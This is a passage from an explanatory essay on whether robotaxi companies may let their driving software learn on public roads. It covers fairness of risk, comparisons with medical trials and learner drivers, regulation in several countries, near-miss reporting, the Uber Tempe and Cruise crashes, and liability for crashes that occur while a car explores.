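The rules give different answers when the harm and the benefit fall in different places. Suppose exploration causes ten extra injury crashes in one district, and the improved cars later prevent 100, but 95 of those are in a richer district where the company runs its service. Rule 1 allows this, but rule 4 forbids it because the test district suffers ten crashes and avoids only five. If the company served both districts and 30 of the 100 prevented crashes were in the test district, rule 4 would allow it. Under rule 5, people could still argue about whether 30% of the benefit is fair for a district that bore all the early harm.

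Another of Hansson's examples supports the companies' case. The managers of a factory with a gas leak can either send in a repairman who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to send him because it is unfair to him. A fleet that explores across a whole city spreads its risk, more like releasing the gas than sending the repairman. One extra injury crash in a city of a million people is roughly a one-in-a-million risk for each of them. The unfairness grows when the risk is concentrated on a few people, such as the children on one bus route or the crew in one construction zone.

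### Do the lives saved settle the matter?

In a *New York Times* essay that Schneier quotes at length in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the American neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that there is a duty to expand driverless services quickly. He compares it to doctors' duty to stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the equivalent of a planeload of people die on US roads every day.

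In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter, initially with 18 other clinicians, that urged governments to remove obstacles to driverless cars. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), the letter cites a study of 56.7 million driverless miles that found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo employees wrote the study. Slotkin says that neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in a self-driving company.

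Schneier contrasts this with the view of someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* and finds it odd that road tests continue after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. This writer argues that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse deaths by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

Both comparisons are flawed. A drug trial doesn't stop whenever a patient dies, because its monitors compare deaths with those in the control group. But its patients have volunteered, and most of them have the disease, whereas a pedestrian has only crossed the road. Slotkin's comparison fails because doctors who stop a trial early go on to prescribe the drug they tested, while a robotaxi company keeps changing its software. Good results over 56.7 million miles are a much stronger reason to keep the releases that drove them on the road than to replace them with a release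 that explores.

London (2020) argues that a more precise medical idea, *equipoise*, can apply to all research on people. Equipoise is genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better. For the driver behind a merging robotaxi, the relevant options are the new software release and the old one, because the old one would otherwise be driving. A new release that is safer than a human driver but more dangerous than the old release would fail this test.

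Supporters of the cars can reply that human drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking. This is a strong reply when a release lowers the risk for everyone, but a release can lower the average risk without doing so. A fleet could halve injuries overall and still be worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, which would make children less safe while making other people safer. Hansson objects that conventional risk analysis lets a large enough benefit to one person justify any risk to another.

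Defenders of testing also point to its record. In testimony to a US House committee, Wolf counted one death in more than a decade of tests and deployments. Human driving results in about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million miles, so Wolf's count is reassuring only if the test fleet drove further than that. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for crashes may delay systems that would greatly reduce the risk. That is a reason not to demand perfection, but it does not justify letting a company choose who bears the risk in the meantime.

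### How far does the learner-driver comparison go?

Society already lets novices practise in traffic. A human learner drives with an instructor, displays a plate that warns others in many countries, and must pass a test before driving alone. A test car with a safety driver looks similar, and people who accept learner drivers seem to have little reason to reject test cars.

People accept the risk from learner drivers largely because it is reciprocal. Most drivers were once learners themselves, and their children may be next, so the arrangement meets Hansson's third rule. A company testing robotaxis puts other road users at risk without facing the same physical danger from learners in return. Learner drivers also share the danger they create, whereas an empty robotaxi has no occupant who could be hurt.

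Scale further weakens the comparison with a novice driver. Suppose a novice makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. The novice then has about a 4% chance of making one during 40 hours of lessons. A policy with the same error rate that drives 3,000 cars for ten hours a day would make an average of 30 dangerous errors every day. These errors are also likely to cluster because all the cars have the same weakness. For example, seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes on one day.

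But scale also lets a fleet learn from fewer failures. If 3,000 human novices each need one frightening skid to respect a wet bend, that takes 3,000 skids, and the next generation has to start again. A fleet may need only a few, because what one car learns is passed to all of them. Other companies' cars don't benefit unless the lessons are shared. Five companies that each need ten skids will have 50 if they keep their lessons secret, and perhaps ten if they share them. Unlike a human learner, who can't hand over a skill that took months to acquire, a company can share a description of the failure and even the recording, so choosing to keep them secret makes other people less safe.

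### Is the trainee surgeon a better comparison?

Medical practitioners also have to learn some skills on live patients, and their early attempts go worse than later ones. In *Medical learning curves and the Kantian ideal*, Le Morvan and Stock conclude that medicine therefore uses some patients only as a means to training, which is inconsistent with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means.

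Brecher disagrees in *Why the Kantian ideal survives medical learning curves; and why it matters*, arguing that anyone who rationally chooses to be a patient must accept that doctors have to learn, because medicine can't exist otherwise. A patient who wanted only experienced surgeons would want something impossible, because every experienced surgeon was once a beginner.

Brecher's argument applies easily to human learners, since roads full of human drivers need new drivers. It applies less well to robotaxis, because roads worked without them for a century, and a cyclist can rationally want roads without machines that are still learning. The argument will grow stronger if self-driving cars become the normal way to travel, but the early tests happen before then.

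The argument for exposing other road users to a system that is still learning covers only what the system can't learn elsewhere. A company can't claim that it had to use public roads to teach a car to stop at a red light, because a simulator can teach that. It has a better case for using them to learn how other drivers react to a driverless car.

A trainee surgeon's patient is in a different position from the driver behind a merging autonomous car. The patient needs the operation, can usually ask who will perform it, and has a senior surgeon in the room. A robotaxi passenger has some of these advantages, having chosen the ride and benefiting from it. The comparison with surgical training therefore justifies more risk to passengers than to people outside the car.

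### Is a deliberate bump worse than an accepted risk of one?

A company can learn from minor collisions, so it might be tempted to cause some. Many philosophers hold that harming someone as a means to an end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect, a view known as the doctrine of double effect. Hansson likewise counts intention, along with agency and consent, among the facts that matter when one person puts another at risk.

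One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the plan would fail without contact. If a car nudges a stranger's bumper to calibrate its distance sensor, the plan fails if the car misses, so the contact is the means. If a car tries to merge into a three-second gap, a clean merge is at least as useful as a scrape, and the company would be glad if its cars never touched anyone. The same question applies to near-misses. Researchers can train simulated cars to crowd the learner, but a company that staged such encounters with strangers on a real road would be using their alarm as a training tool, even if no cars touched.

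The likelihood and severity of harm matter as well as intention. Deliberately scratching a car at 3 km/h and paying for the damage may be a smaller wrong than accepting a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unintended motorway crash. Deliberate damage to a stranger's car is also easier to avoid, because a company can buy old cars and bump them on its own land, or get an owner's permission in advance. Cases of accepted risk are harder to judge, because a company can describe almost any reckless trial as one in which it hoped nothing would go wrong.

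### Who carries the risk?

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. For robotaxis, the method gives roughly the following result.

| Person | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company manager | Little more than anyone else | Yes | Yes |
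| Passenger | Yes | Yes | Only whether to ride |
| Driver in an area with service | Yes | Perhaps later | Only through public officials |
| Pedestrian in a test area without service | Yes | Only if traffic becomes safer | Only through public officials |
| Worker in a road construction zone | Yes, close to a known weakness | Only if traffic becomes safer | Hardly at all |

People outside the car carry more of the risk than a count of crashes suggests. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty robotaxi, so anyone hurt in them was outside it. Pedestrians and cyclists also have no seat belt or airbag. But they may gain the most if the cars work well, and the doctors' letter cites a reduction in crashes involving them.

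There is little evidence on how exposure varies by neighbourhood. Waymo's early tests in San Francisco took place where human drivers crashed less than the county average, which suggests that the company did not begin on the most dangerous streets. Crash rates don't show how rich or poor those areas were, though. To compare exposure by income, researchers would need the mileage by location that the IIHS team wants companies to report.

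The same injury can also do more harm to a poor person. Widen's *Highly Automated Vehicles & Discrimination Against Low-Income Persons* (2022) criticises laws that allow road tests without requiring a reasonable level of insurance. Someone without savings may lose a home while waiting for a company to pay. As for the benefits, Route Fifty's *As Self-Driving Cars Hit the Streets, New Equity Concerns Emerge* (2022) lists proposals to guarantee service in every part of a community and to let people order a car without a smartphone or bank account. These would help meet Hansson's demand for a fair share.

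Surveys show that many people have not accepted sharing the road with a system that is still learning. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports a British survey that asked about labels.

| Late 2021, Britain | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the road with self-driving vehicles | 55% | 26% |
| Riding in one | 58% | 24% |

Comfort rose slightly between 2016 and 2018–19 but had fallen by 2021, despite growing investment and publicity. Tennant and colleagues also surveyed 1,890 people in the United States in early 2022, and many of the results were very similar. The sample included 152 people from the county around Phoenix, where test cars had been on the roads for years, but a group that small has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

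These answers predate most of today's robotaxi service, and people can be uncomfortable with something without refusing it. In an April 2026 UK poll, Opinium found people more open to driverless vehicles for specific practical uses than in general. When it asked whether only companies from the UK or allied countries should operate them there, 35% did not know. A company can't assume that people who haven't yet formed a view agree.

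### What would make the risk fair?

Van de Poel wants experimenters to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning first, contain harm, inform people, obtain legitimate approval and compensate for irreversible harm. *Entrepreneur* reports that the ethicist Patrick Lin regards road tests as research on human subjects that should perhaps need an ethics board's approval. TRL's *Assuring the Safety of Connected and Automated Vehicle Trials* explains that British guidance already covers openness and public engagement in trials. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) makes a philosophical case for sharing the data that private companies' cars collect about the public. Together, these partly overlapping proposals suggest six conditions for a first trial of three-second gaps.

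| Condition | What the company would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No safer way to learn | Show that simulation and track tests can't answer the question | The company knows the alternatives best and has a reason to dismiss them |
| A cap on harm | Stop after a set number of crashes or near-misses | Injuries are too rare to reveal a modest increase |
| Public notice | Label the cars and publish routes and dates | People learn about the risk but still can't refuse it |
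| Independent review | Let an outside board approve and halt the trial | The board depends on the company's data |
| Compensation | Pay promptly for harm, whoever was at fault | Money can't reverse a death |
| Shared lessons | Publish what went wrong and how to prevent it | Rivals gain from miles they didn't pay for |

A cap on injury crashes protects against a disastrous policy but hardly against a slightly worse one. Suppose a trial covers 10 million miles, a fleet normally has one injury crash per million miles, and the board will stop the trial at the sixteenth such crash. A trial that adds no risk would reach the cap about 5% of the time, one that raises the risk by 10% would reach it about 9% of the time, and one that doubles the risk would reach it about 84% of the time. The board therefore also needs a limit on near-misses.

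Both critics and people who want faster deployment support sharing lessons. Axios reports that the doctors' letter calls for standard federal data reporting by every self-driving company, because so far only Waymo publishes the kind of data clinicians need. Companies have a fair interest in protecting their software, but they could still publish a description of a failure, the conditions that produced it and a test that detects it, without revealing how their own policy passes the test.

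Independent review is simplest for a frozen release. For a car that learns online, the review board would have to approve limits on what the car may try and require a new review whenever the company wants to widen them.

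## What does the law allow, and who answers for a learning error?

Public authorities already do part of a review board's work. They can intervene when a company wants to test a car or carry passengers, when it changes the software, and after something goes wrong. Several of the most important rules do not apply yet.

| Place | In force in early December 2026 | Not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal crash-reporting order and recall law | Three bills in Congress; planned federal tests of driving behaviour |
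| California | Testing and operating rules adopted in April 2026 | – |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 on approving automated driving systems | UN regulation on the same subject; new product liability rules |
| United Kingdom | Permits for driverless passenger services | The full authorisation scheme of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| Germany | 2021 law on autonomous driving | – |
| China | Local rules; national control of software updates | Mandatory national safety standard, from July 1, 2027 |

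### Permission to test

A company needs no federal permit to test a self-driving car in the United States if the vehicle meets the ordinary safety standards, which manufacturers certify themselves. Vehicles that don't meet them need an exemption. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the federal government opened its exemption programme for automated vehicles to US-built models in April 2025. States set most of the other rules.

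California requires a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles for each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Testing over these distances can reveal a bad system but is not enough to show that a system is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a reportable crash is consistent with a rate of up to 60 such crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study. A policy five times as crash-prone as a human driver would still have a 36% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a reportable crash.

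Britain requires no special permit for a trial if the car is roadworthy and insured and a safety driver or remote operator can take control. Germany requires constant supervision of the vehicle and a testing permit from its Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The EU leaves the regulation of road trials to its member states. In China, cities often set the rules, and Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) calls the resulting system fragmented and opaque.

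These rules mostly determine who must watch the car, where it may drive and who pays for damage. They rarely limit which maneuvers it may try, so a company with a valid testing permit can usually decide for itself whether the car should attempt a three-second gap.

### Permission to carry passengers

To run a service in California, a company must submit a safety case covering five areas, including "artificial intelligence safety". Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department approves the application if testing satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and it may consult outside experts. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules don't change the commission's separate requirements, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*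 (2026).

There is no equivalent federal approval. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a safety case for every automated driving system, though Smart Cities Dive reports that manufacturers could certify their own under the draft. A House subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). A second bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, went to the full House in May. A third, the BUILD America 250 Act, would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles that cross state lines. A committee voted 62 to 2 in its favour (Holland & Knight, 2026), but it had gone no further by mid-November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) described a campaign to abandon it.

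NHTSA is planning tests of "behavioral competencies". Its head told Bloomberg he wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether a vehicle passes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends.

The EU requires type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 applies this to fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it covered small series of up to 1,500 vehicles per type per year. Each country still decides where approved vehicles may run. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, a state authority approves the operating area, and a human "technical supervisor" must be available to authorise manoeuvres or switch the system off.

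In June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is for countries that use type approval. Under the treaty behind it, governments have six months to object before it can take effect, so it can't be in force in early December. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into its own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, and a combination of virtual, track and road tests.

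Britain has brought one part of its Automated Vehicles Act into force early. Since May 15, 2026, companies can apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver. Permits last up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026). Local licensing authorities must also consent to any service that resembles a taxi. Under the rest of the Act, an authorised car will have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

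China's new standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 systems, which need a human ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one within their operating limits. From July 2027, new models that fail it can't get type approval, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026) reports that the assessment includes a safety case.

### What the standards ask of a learning component

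California requires each part of the safety case to follow "relevant standards and best practices". The three documents that matter most for learning systems are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work correctly while the network that processes its images fails to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce known hazards, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring vehicles after release because some hazards appear only in use.

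UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain, including *safety performance indicators* attached to the claims in the case. Suppose a company claims that its cars leave enough room when they merge. A suitable indicator would be the share of merges that force the driver behind to brake hard. If these near-misses push the share above its limit, the claim is wrong and the company has to revise the case, even if nobody has crashed.

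Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, must set safety requirements for both the training data and the trained network, and explain why the data are adequate. After release, they must watch for conditions that differ from those in the data and reassess the system when necessary. For example, a fleet trained in Phoenix would need new evidence of safety before it drove through snow.

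None of these documents supplies a number for acceptable exploration. A company still has to choose its own cost budget and defend it.

### May a policy change itself while it carries passengers?

In the United States, it probably may, provided that the company stays within its permit and the car remains safe. Federal law requires no approval of software before release. California lists seven changes that need approval in advance:

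- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

The list of changes that need approval does not include changes to the driving policy, so a car could learn to accept three-second gaps without a new application. It would need one to start driving in fog if its permit excluded fog. Under the list, a change like the prediction update behind Waymo's school-bus fault would not need approval either.

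Other parts of the California rules make online learning legally risky. A company must certify that its tests show the vehicles are safe, which is hard when the driving policy keeps changing. The department can also immediately suspend the permit of a company that deploys functions it did not disclose.

UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU, requires a manufacturer to check whether a software update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must have the approval extended before releasing the update. A driving policy that changes by itself gives the manufacturer no chance to make that check. German vehicles need the same kind of approval. Since 2021, China's industry ministry has barred companies from adding or updating automated driving functions online without its approval. In Britain, what is allowed depends on the conditions in each permit. No court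 appears to have ruled on online learning under any of these regimes.

Requiring a full assessment of every change would in effect ban online learning. A company applying for one of California's seven changes has to test for at least 25,000 miles. That takes 1,000 hours at 25 miles an hour, but the policy in *Learning to Drive in a Day* changed after every episode.

A regulator could instead approve the limits of learning in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and can then make those changes without a new application. For a car, such a plan might keep the safety filter and the shortest permitted gap fixed, and let the policy learn only within those limits. The UN's experts have not yet decided how to treat updates. GlobalAutoRegs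 (2026) lists system updates, thresholds and in-service monitoring among their remaining tasks.

### Which near-misses and minor collisions must a company report?

US federal rules do not require companies to report near-misses. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order runs until April 2028 and covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact.

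| Event involving a robotaxi | Federal report |
|---|---|
| It knocks down a cyclist, who is bruised | Within five days |
| It hits a car, which has to be towed away | Within five days |
| It scrapes a parked car and causes $400 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| Another driver bumps it and causes $400 of damage | None |
| It touches a chain and leaves no mark | None |
| It merges tightly, and the driver behind brakes hard | None |
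| It passes a stopped school bus | None |

The threshold for reporting minor collisions is fairly sensible. If the robotaxi hits something and does any damage, the company must report it. The order mainly leaves out small bumps by other drivers, which usually reveal less about the robotaxi's policy. The tight merge would count if the driver behind braked and a third car hit her, because the order counts a vehicle as involved in a crash if it allegedly contributed to it. For cars with driver assistance, which a human must supervise, companies have to report only serious crashes.

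The public reports under the order still omit much of the information most useful for learning. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without a collision, so crash reports would not have revealed the pattern. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the description of the crash confidential. If the version is withheld, outsiders can't compare one release with the next. The order also doesn't require companies to report the mileage outsiders would need to calculate a crash rate.

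California's new rules go further, requiring data on hard braking, system failures, stranded vehicles and miles driven. Hard braking is a rough proxy for near-misses. It will show when a robotaxi brakes late for a pedestrian, but not when the robotaxi forces someone else to brake or never notices the pedestrian.

The same rules move away from counting takeovers. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records support for reporting system failures instead of disengagements. Takeover counts depend heavily on the supervisor, but engineers normally use "system failure" to mean a malfunction, so the new data would omit cases where a safety driver takes over because a working car has chosen a poor gap in traffic. Researchers have trained cars on that kind of event.

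Germany comes closest to a rule on near-misses. Its 2021 law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data when a technical supervisor intervenes, when the car swerves unexpectedly, and during conflicts, including near-accidents. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can demand the data. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-critical events. British permits can include conditions on sharing data. China's national rules for road tests focus on serious crashes, which companies must report within 24 hours.

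Requiring a report on every near-miss would be impractical. At the hypothetical rate of 10,000 per million miles used earlier, Waymo would have filed about 120,000 reports a month in the first half of 2026. Regulators could learn more if companies reported monthly near-miss rates for each software version, using one agreed measure of closeness, and submitted full recordings of a small random sample. Under the reporting threshold, a company can still learn from its own near-misses, but it doesn't have to share them with competitors, researchers or the public.

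### The death in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

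The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. At about 43 mph, the car would cover 23 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needed to stop with full braking on a good surface. But Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in.

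The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency, and traced all three failures to a weak safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

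In the 18 months before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and minor incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Nobody could have learned from these incidents that the software could not track a person crossing in the dark.

In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in charge of the case, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so no civil court decided whether the company had been negligent.

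The only person convicted was therefore the one whose attention the company had relied on as its last safeguard. A prosecutor can prove fairly easily that a driver was watching a phone, but will find it much harder to prove that a company committed a crime when fatal decisions like the one-second delay and the use of a single supervisor were made by different people at different times.

### What Cruise left out

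On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, as it was designed to do after such impacts. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph and seriously injured her.

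The first impact would have been hard to avoid. The dragging was a software error and the most important lesson of the crash, but Cruise failed to tell regulators about it clearly. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise maintained it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video, and that employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it.

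The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. It later paid $112,500 in a settlement with California's Public Utilities Commission and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

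The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permits did far more damage. Under California's current rules, the department can still suspend a permit immediately for misrepresenting safety information. Britain's 2024 Act goes further by making it a criminal offence to misstate or withhold safety information, but the offence is part of an authorisation scheme that is not yet fully in force.

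### If the car was exploring when it crashed

Suppose a robotaxi pulls into a three-second gap partly to find out whether it works, and the driver behind is hurt. In most US states, she could sue the company for *negligence*. She would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula, in which a defendant is negligent if

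B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss.

In the earlier example, exploring for 10 million miles adds one expected injury crash. Under the formula, if such a crash costs $500,000, the company was negligent to skip simulation and track tests that would have taught the same lesson for $200,000, but not if they would have cost $5 million. The company might also argue that giving up the trial would have denied future road users the safety gained from it, which would raise B. No court appears to have decided whether benefits to strangers years later can excuse a risk that a company deliberately imposed on the injured driver.

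A company that deliberately has its car bump someone commits an intentional wrong, and good research aims would be a weak defence. US law also treats a person as intending a result that they know is substantially certain to follow from their actions. A company that explores for long enough can be almost certain that somebody will get hurt. However, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, suggests confining this rule to cases with a particular victim or a small group of potential victims. Under that limit, the rule would not normally cover an exploring fleet, though it might cover tests aimed at one school or one construction crew.

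Both sides could use the company's records. A lawyer for the injured driver could present a constrained learner's cost budget as proof that the company knowingly accepted injuries, which can lead a jury to award punitive damages. The company could present the budget as proof of care, since an unconstrained learner would have had no limit. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a death that involved its Autopilot driver-assistance system. That case concerned how Tesla had designed and marketed a system for supervised driving, and it did not involve exploration.

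The driver could also claim under *product liability*, which concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of its maker. For a defective design, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. In a learning fleet, the previous software release is often such an alternative, because it might have waited for a longer gap. With online learning, she might argue that this particular car had drifted from its intended design, as if it had left the factory with a faulty part. US courts have not settled how that argument applies to a driving policy that is meant to change. They also disagree about when software is a product, and a company that sells rides in its own cars may argue that it supplies only a service.

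EU Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise later from updates under its control. An injured person still has to prove the defect, but a court can presume it if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

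In some countries, the injured driver would not need to prove a defect or negligence to be paid. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes, regardless of fault, up to €10 million when an autonomous system was driving. In Britain, when a car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident, the insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In Shenzhen, China, the owner or manager of a driverless car must pay first and can then claim against the manufacturer. Under these rules, whether the car was exploring matters less to the victim than to the companies that later dispute who should bear the cost.

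That argument, like any US lawsuit, depends on proof of what the car was doing. California requires a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The data would show the gap and the speed, but not why the policy chose to merge. With a frozen release, experts can run the same version on the recorded data and see whether it makes the same choice. With online learning, they can do that only if the company saved the policy as it was at that moment and recorded any random noise added to its commands.
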